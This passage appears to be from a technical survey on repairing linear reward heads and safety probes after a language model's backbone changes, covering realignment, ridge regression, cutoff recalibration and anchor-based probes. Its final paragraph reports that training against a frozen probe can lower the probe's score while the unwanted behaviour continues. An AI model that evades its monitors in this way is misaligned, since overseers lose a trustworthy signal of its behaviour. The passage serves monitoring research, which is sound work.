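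Restoring a probe's AUC doesn't restore its cutoff, however. Shire and Kim tried realignment on three groups of nine updates, whose probes had lost too little AUC to need repair by Duan's criteria. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases when they realigned with a map fitted by ridge regression, and in 13 when they used a rotation. Setting a new cutoff on stored harmless prompts, without realigning, worked better. The average false-alarm rate was within 2 per cent of the target in the nine cases they report for this method.

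They also describe a study of probes carried through the training stages of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models. Realignment closed much of the gap, but a realigned probe sometimes performed worse than a refit probe, or even worse than the old probe left unchanged, so Duan's perfect record on two models is unlikely to hold everywhere.

Some readouts may need less repair because of how researchers build them. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tested probes that read a text's angular distances from anchor examples instead of its raw coordinates. Those distances stay the same if a new model rotates all the hidden states together. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUC after adapter training, while probes with anchors at six layers lost fewer than 5 on average. Probes with anchors at a single layer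 did worse than standard ones on the 7-billion-parameter model. An existing reward head would need retraining to use anchor distances.

### A shortcut for linear heads

Direct matching and regression on the old scores give the same linear head, as the discussion of stitching explained, so realignment doesn't require fitting a map between hidden states at all. In the notation used for CKA, $H$ and $H_0$ hold the centred new and old hidden states of $n$ responses. If $n$ is large enough for $H^{\top}H$ to have an inverse, the least-squares map from new to old is

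$$M = (H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}H_0.$$

Applying the old weights $w$ to the mapped states $HM$ is the same as using a new head with weights

$$v = Mw = (H^{\top}H)^{-1}H^{\top}(H_0w).$$

$H_0w$ is the list of old scores, apart from a constant, so the right-hand side is the ordinary regression of the old scores on the new hidden states. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the same relation to transfer probes between models with a ridge map.

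For vectors of 4,096 coordinates, the map has about 16.8 million entries and the head has 4,096. The regression also needs only the old scores, so a developer who kept them can still repair the head after deleting the old hidden states, or even the old model.

The new head's constant has to be the average old score minus $v$ times the average new hidden state. The constant doesn't affect AUC, as the same paper notes, but it does affect which scores pass a fixed cutoff. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) makes the equivalent correction when it uses a rotation to move a classifier's head between networks.

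The equivalence fails if the map has to be a rotation. If the new backbone doubles the coordinate that the head reads, regression halves the weight and restores the old scores, but a rotation leaves them doubled. If the developer cares only about rankings within each prompt, it makes sense to subtract each prompt's averages from both the scores and the hidden states before the regression, so that shifts between prompts don't affect the fit.

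Several readouts can share one repair. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) fits a ridge map only to the part of the old hidden state that a collection of probes reads. This approach is a middle option between matching the whole state and matching a single score.

### When examples are fewer than coordinates

With 1,000 responses and 4,096 coordinates, $H^{\top}H$ has no inverse, so plain least squares has no single solution. Ridge regression does:

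$$v = (H^{\top}H + \alpha I)^{-1}H^{\top}(H_0w).$$

The equivalence with realignment still holds if the map uses the same penalty $\alpha$ for every coordinate.

The penalty shrinks the fitted weight most along directions where the new hidden states have small values. If their squared values along a principal direction add up to $s$, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised weight there by $s/(s+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 10$, a direction with $s = 100$ keeps 91 per cent of its weight and one with $s = 1$ keeps 9 per cent. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing this penalty for maps between models. A small penalty lets the fit amplify directions with small $s$, while a large one pulls the fit towards the map used to compute the best rotation.

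Strong regularisation protects against noise but may discard a property that the backbone stores in a direction with little variance. Duan suspects that personal information is stored this way. The developer should choose $\alpha$ by testing on held-out prompts, and should check each domain for pairs whose ranking has reversed as well as checking the average error.

When the new backbone is a lightly changed version of the old one, shrinking towards zero seems the wrong default. An alternative is to penalise distance from the old weights:

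$$\min_v \; \lVert Hv - H_0w \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert v - w \rVert^2.$$

A very large $\alpha$ leaves the old head almost unchanged, and a small one approaches the plain regression. The head keeps its old weights in directions for which the sample contains no evidence. This is a standard variation on ridge regression, but nobody seems to have tested it on transplanted reward heads.

### What matching the old scores preserves

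A realigned head copies the original's mistakes, so removing specific flaws requires labelled examples of them, as in HARVE.

The repair is also reliable only on the kinds of text used to fit it. Suppose a developer realigns the merged maths reward model using ordinary conversation. In that text, the hidden states may hardly vary along the directions that separate sound proofs from faulty ones, so ridge regression will give those directions almost no weight. The repaired head could then match the old scores on conversation but make little use of the mathematical knowledge the merge was meant to add.

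Adding maths solutions to the sample doesn't solve this, because the old scores for them are the ones that the merge was meant to improve. A better option is to use old scores only where the developer trusts them, and preference labels elsewhere:

$$\min_v \; \sum_{\text{trusted}} (v \cdot h' - r)^2 \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{labelled}} \log \sigma\big(v \cdot (h'_c - h'_r)\big).$$

Here $r$ is the old score with its average subtracted, as for the hidden states, $h'_c$ and $h'_r$ are the new hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the labels. The old scores keep the head's scale steady for conversation, while the labels train it to use the new knowledge. This too is an untested proposal that follows from the algebra.

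### Choosing a repair

If only the offset or scale has changed, and by the same amount for every prompt, the head can stay as it is. The developer sets a new cutoff on stored responses, or adjusts the penalty coefficient $\beta$ in reinforcement learning.

Realignment is suitable when the new backbone should behave like the old one, as with a quantized model or one fine-tuned for another purpose, and a linear readout can still predict the old scores well. It is the natural choice when no labels are available.

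Refitting with labels is better when the new backbone has knowledge that the old scores don't reflect, as in the maths merge. The labels need to cover the new domain and include pairs in which length and style conflict with correctness.

If even a well-fitted linear head falls short, the backbone needs retraining along with the head. The Gemma comparison suggests that this is likely for a language model that has never had reward training.

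It is often best to keep the old model for scoring if the new backbone was only meant to save memory or keep up with a release. Running the old model takes extra compute, but its scores need no repair. The case for keeping it is stronger when the scored backbone is itself being trained, because each update can make a repair obsolete. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe's score can fall during such training while the unwanted behaviour continues. Reading from a frozen copy of the backbone avoids that drift.
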